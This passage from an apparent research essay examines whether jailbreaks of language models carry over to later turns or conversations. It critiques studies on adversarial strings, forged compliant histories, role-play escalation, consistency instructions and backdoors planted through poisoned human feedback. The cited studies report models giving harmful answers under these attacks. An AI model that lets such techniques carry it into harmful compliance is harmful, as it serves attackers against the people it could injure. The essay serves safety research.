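Models sometimes complied with the second question even though the first attack had failed. Yang and colleagues report average rates of 9.1% to 10.7% for the four attacks, but do not make clear whether these are shares of all follow-ups or only of those after a failure. If they are shares of all follow-ups, models attacked with the gibberish strings complied with 26% of unrelated questions after a success and 17% after a failure. If they are shares of only those after a failure, the figures are 35% and 9%.

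Under both readings, models complied more often after a success, as carry-over would predict. But these figures pool 15 models, and the easily broken ones, which supply most of the first-turn successes, would probably comply more at the second turn anyway. Comparing results within one model avoids this problem. Llama 2 7B complied with 8% to 10% of unrelated questions after a successful string, depending on the reading, and about 2% after a failed one.

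Even this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful reply. The search produces a separate string for each question, and the string stays in the context, so one strong enough to overcome the first refusal may also weaken the next. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the strings succeeded on only 5.6% of first questions, but the model answered 11.3% of second questions. At least half of those second harmful answers therefore followed a failed attack, so an earlier success can't have caused them. The string might have caused them, or the model might have answered those questions anyway.

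The researchers also counted the questions that a model answered at the second turn but not when attacked directly. This gain averaged 9% to 12%, and on two models it nearly doubled when the number of follow-ups per first question rose from 10 to 200. Repeated sampling alone would produce this kind of growth, since each question was then asked far more often.

### The jump at the third turn

*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* measured compliance in conversations of up to five turns. With gibberish strings, Llama 2 7B complied 3.75% of the time at turn two, then 78.32%, 80.23% and 67.09% at turns three, four and five. Llama 2 13B's rate rose from 3.19% at turn two to about 80% at turn three and stayed there. These jumps could mean that a single answer at turn two switched each model into a different state.

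The table's caption names the set of related questions but calls the follow-ups irrelevant. The turn-two figures exactly match those for unrelated questions, but the later turns could have used either kind. If they used related questions, some of the jump comes from switching to easier questions.

The denominator probably changes as well. Yang and colleagues explain that a model that responds at the second turn is highly likely to respond at later ones, which suggests that they counted later turns only in conversations that had already succeeded. If so, 3.75% is about 120 of the 3,200 conversations, and 78.32% is a share of those 120. If each later turn also counts only conversations that succeeded at the turn before, about 1.6% of the original conversations produced a harmful answer at every turn from the second to the fifth.

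Selecting conversations in this way can create the jump without any change of state. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 conversations the model complies 80% of the time at every turn, regardless of what it did on earlier turns, and in the other 950 it never complies. The 50 might differ because their attack text is unusually effective. At turn two the model complies in 40 conversations, or 4%. If researchers look only at those 40, it complies at turn three in 32 of them, or 80%. Over all 1,000 conversations, the rate at turn three is still 4%.

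More generally, let $p$ be the model's probability of complying at each turn in a given conversation. It differs between conversations but stays fixed within each one. The success rate at turn three among conversations that succeeded at turn two is

$$P(\text{turn 3} \mid \text{turn 2}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ denotes an average over conversations and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance. In the example, the average is 0.04 and the variance is 0.0304, which gives $0.04 + 0.76 = 0.80$. Any variation between conversations makes the later rate higher than the earlier one, and the effect is largest when success is rare overall but common in a few conversations.

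A real change of state could produce the same figures. The model might have a 4% chance of complying at turn two in every conversation, and an 80% chance of complying again at the next turn if it did. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could insert a compliant reply at turn two in all 1,000 conversations, in place of whatever the model wrote. If the model complies only in the 50 weak conversations, it should comply in about 40 at turn three. If the inserted reply changes the model's state, it should comply in about 800.

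*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) reports second-turn success above 75% on every model tested. But this study too counted only conversations in which the first attack had worked, and the second request was to refine the same harmful answer.

### Experiments that end at the first success

Most newer work on long conversations cannot measure carry-over, because the conversation stops once the attack has worked. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, give a general definition meant to cover them all. If $s_t$ is the judge's score at turn $t$, $\tau$ the threshold for success and $N$ the maximum number of turns, an attack succeeds when

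$$\exists\, t \le N \ \text{ such that } \ s_t \ge \tau$$

The procedure records a success and ends at the first turn where the model gives a harmful answer. Researchers therefore learn how many turns it took to get that answer, but not how the model would respond on the next turn.

Stopping at the first jailbreak also affects what the later turns seem to show. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacking model pursue five harmful goals in conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations produced a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11, the models' scores varied at first, then settled towards refusal by rounds six to ten.

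This is some evidence that current models can become firmer under repeated pressure. But only conversations without a successful jailbreak reached the later rounds, so those rounds excluded the most vulnerable conversations. The attacks may also have weakened. Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacking model on single messages, and during development had seen such models gradually abandon their goals in long conversations. Because there was only one conversation for each goal and model, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

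*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds the opposite trend. Models that refused at first became substantially more likely to comply as an adversarial user persisted. Their share of safe replies began to fall around the third or fourth turn, then fell more gradually. The researchers followed the conversations to a depth of 101. The paper suggests that a model's earlier accommodating replies may reinforce the trend, even when the user's later messages are less openly hostile.

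This would be carry-over if the model's earlier replies caused it. But the adversarial user also kept pressing the model, and the context kept growing. Keeping the user's messages the same while replacing the model's accommodating replies would help separate these influences.

### Changing the history while keeping the question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, came closer to such a test. They built role-play conversations that led models step by step towards a harmful answer, then altered the earlier turns and kept the final question the same. Compliance fell when they shuffled the turns or removed some. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, particularly near the end of the conversation or in place of the opening turn.

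These interventions show that the history affects the final answer, which comparing successful and failed conversations could not establish. They don't show which part of the history is responsible, because shuffling and cutting change the attacker's messages and the model's replies together. Every prompt in the researchers' framework also restates the role, so the attack is present again at each turn.

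On Llama 3 8B, the full method succeeded on 94% of requests. Removing the accumulated history lowered this by 25.5 points to about 68%, the largest drop from removing any one component. The role and the softened wording were apparently enough for most of the requests, although Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated context.

Their measurements inside Llama 3 8B fit this reading. The strength of the refusal direction in the final layer was 2.35 for the original harmful prompt. It fell to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Roughly 94% of the drop came at the first turn, before a series of its own compliant replies could have influenced the model, although the researchers describe a steady drift away from refusal. The 2.35 figure comes from a bluntly worded request and the rest from a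 softened one, so some of the drop reflects the change of wording.

The five models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, tested eight newer models without jailbreak text in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They took real cybersecurity questions from a public forum and placed two identical forged exchanges before each one, in which an assistant either accepted or refused the same question. The exchanges where the assistant accepted resemble the condition with a compliant reply and no attack, although the model had not written the reply itself.

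The main comparison used 50 ambiguous questions, whose answers could help either an attacker or a defender. The table shows how many of the 50 each model fully answered.

| Model | No history | After forged refusals | After forged acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 39 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 24 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 21 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 20 | 36 |
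| MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 25 | 44 |
| GLM-5 | 38 | 19 | 47 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 48 | 46 | 50 |
| All models | 75.3% | 57.8% | 81.0% |

Refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 percentage points, about three times as much as acceptances raised it. In a repeat of the test on fewer questions, with several replies to each, refusals still lowered compliance but acceptances no longer raised it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered fewer questions after acceptances than with no history. Where acceptances did raise compliance, the forged reply had already answered the same question, so the model only had to repeat that answer.

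In a test more relevant to carry-over, the researchers took 20 of the ambiguous questions and replaced the accepted exchange with an unrelated one about resetting a password. Compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after the unrelated acceptance and 77% after an acceptance of the same question. Much of the 26-point gap between the first two figures could come from the refusals, which lower compliance by themselves. The team does not report how often the models answered these 20 questions with no history, so it is unclear whether any helpful reply makes a model more willing to help with other things.

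These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, since most models answered most of the ambiguous questions anyway. Yang, Hong and colleagues describe one clearly high-risk question, about getting around a limit on login attempts, that MiniMax M2.5 refused when asked directly but answered after forged acceptances. This is a single case, and the forged reply again concerned the same question.

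A longer history can also make models more cautious. In another part of the study, each conversation covered a task in stages before a final request for one more version of the result. Compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Of the replies that changed from an answer to a refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. Two of OpenAI's models complied more often.

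*History Anchors* (2026) separates the effect of a harmful history from the effect of an instruction to continue it. Models chose one of four actions in each of 100 scenarios, with three harmful steps already on record. With only this history, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt asking the model to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, the same models chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time.

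The result may not apply to chat, because the task was a choice between listed actions and no jailbreak had produced the harmful steps. It is still the clearest evidence on current models that earlier harmful behavior does not necessarily continue by itself, and that an instruction in the context can make it continue. If Skeleton Key's effect lasts, the cause is therefore more likely to be the rule the model accepted than its harmful answers.

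### Returning to refusal

Some evidence suggests that models can recover between turns as well as within a single reply, despite Nardo's Waluigi argument. The figures in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* are ambiguous, but on any reading the models mostly did not answer an unrelated question after a gibberish string had succeeded. Even in conversations where Llama 2 7B had given a harmful answer at turn two, it apparently did not give one at turn three about a fifth of the time. In some of these cases, the model may have given a useless reply rather than refused.

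Lu and colleagues' insider-trading conversation supports the same conclusion. Qwen went back to refusing in half of the reruns, even though the attack text was still in the context. Harmless turns had evidently weakened the text's influence, which suggests that researchers measuring persistence should vary what the user asks in between.

Asking a model to check its answer may sometimes be enough to end a jailbroken state. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines models that act for a company and may break a regulation when an employee pushes them to. When the user neutrally asked them to check their answer, models that had followed the rule kept to it 80% to 100% of the time, while those that had broken it frequently corrected themselves. GLM instead tended to abandon correct answers and stick to violations. These models broke rules under ordinary pressure, so a jailbreak that explicitly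 tells a model to ignore objections might be harder to undo this way.

Ending the conversation is a more reliable remedy than persuading the model to change course. A product that did this after a harmful exchange would remove both the attack and the compliant reply from the context. The user could try the same jailbreak in a new chat, but would have to start from the beginning. In the multi-turn experiments, the attacker or the test software decides when to end the conversation, so the results don't show how well a model would judge when to stop.

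### Lasting beyond one conversation

An effect can carry over to a new conversation only if something outside the old one stores it. The possible ways of storing it differ in what they preserve and whom they affect.

| What holds the effect | Later turns of the same chat | The user's next chat | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack text or compliant reply in the context | Possible | No | No |
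| Text saved by a memory feature | Possible | Possible, if the product loads it | Not normally |
| Changed weights | Possible | Yes | Yes |

If a jailbreak got the model to accept a rule and a memory feature saved that rule, the next chat would begin with it in the context. This would look like a lasting change in the model, but deleting the saved note would undo it. The test for carry-over also applies here, with the saved note as the only text left from the original attack. A note that the user enjoys crime novels should have much less effect than one telling the model to answer everything.

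Jailbreaks that come from changed weights are a separate case. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied how an attacker could plant a backdoor, a universal jailbreak of the kind NIST describes, by corrupting the human feedback a developer uses for training.

A backdoor takes effect only when the trigger phrase is in the context, so a backdoored model can behave normally in every conversation without it. Clearing the context ends the jailbroken state, but the model remains susceptible to the trigger in later conversations, including those with other people. Removing the backdoor requires changing the weights again. An ordinary jailbreak leaves no backdoor, so if the same text works again in a new chat, it is exploiting a weakness the model already had.
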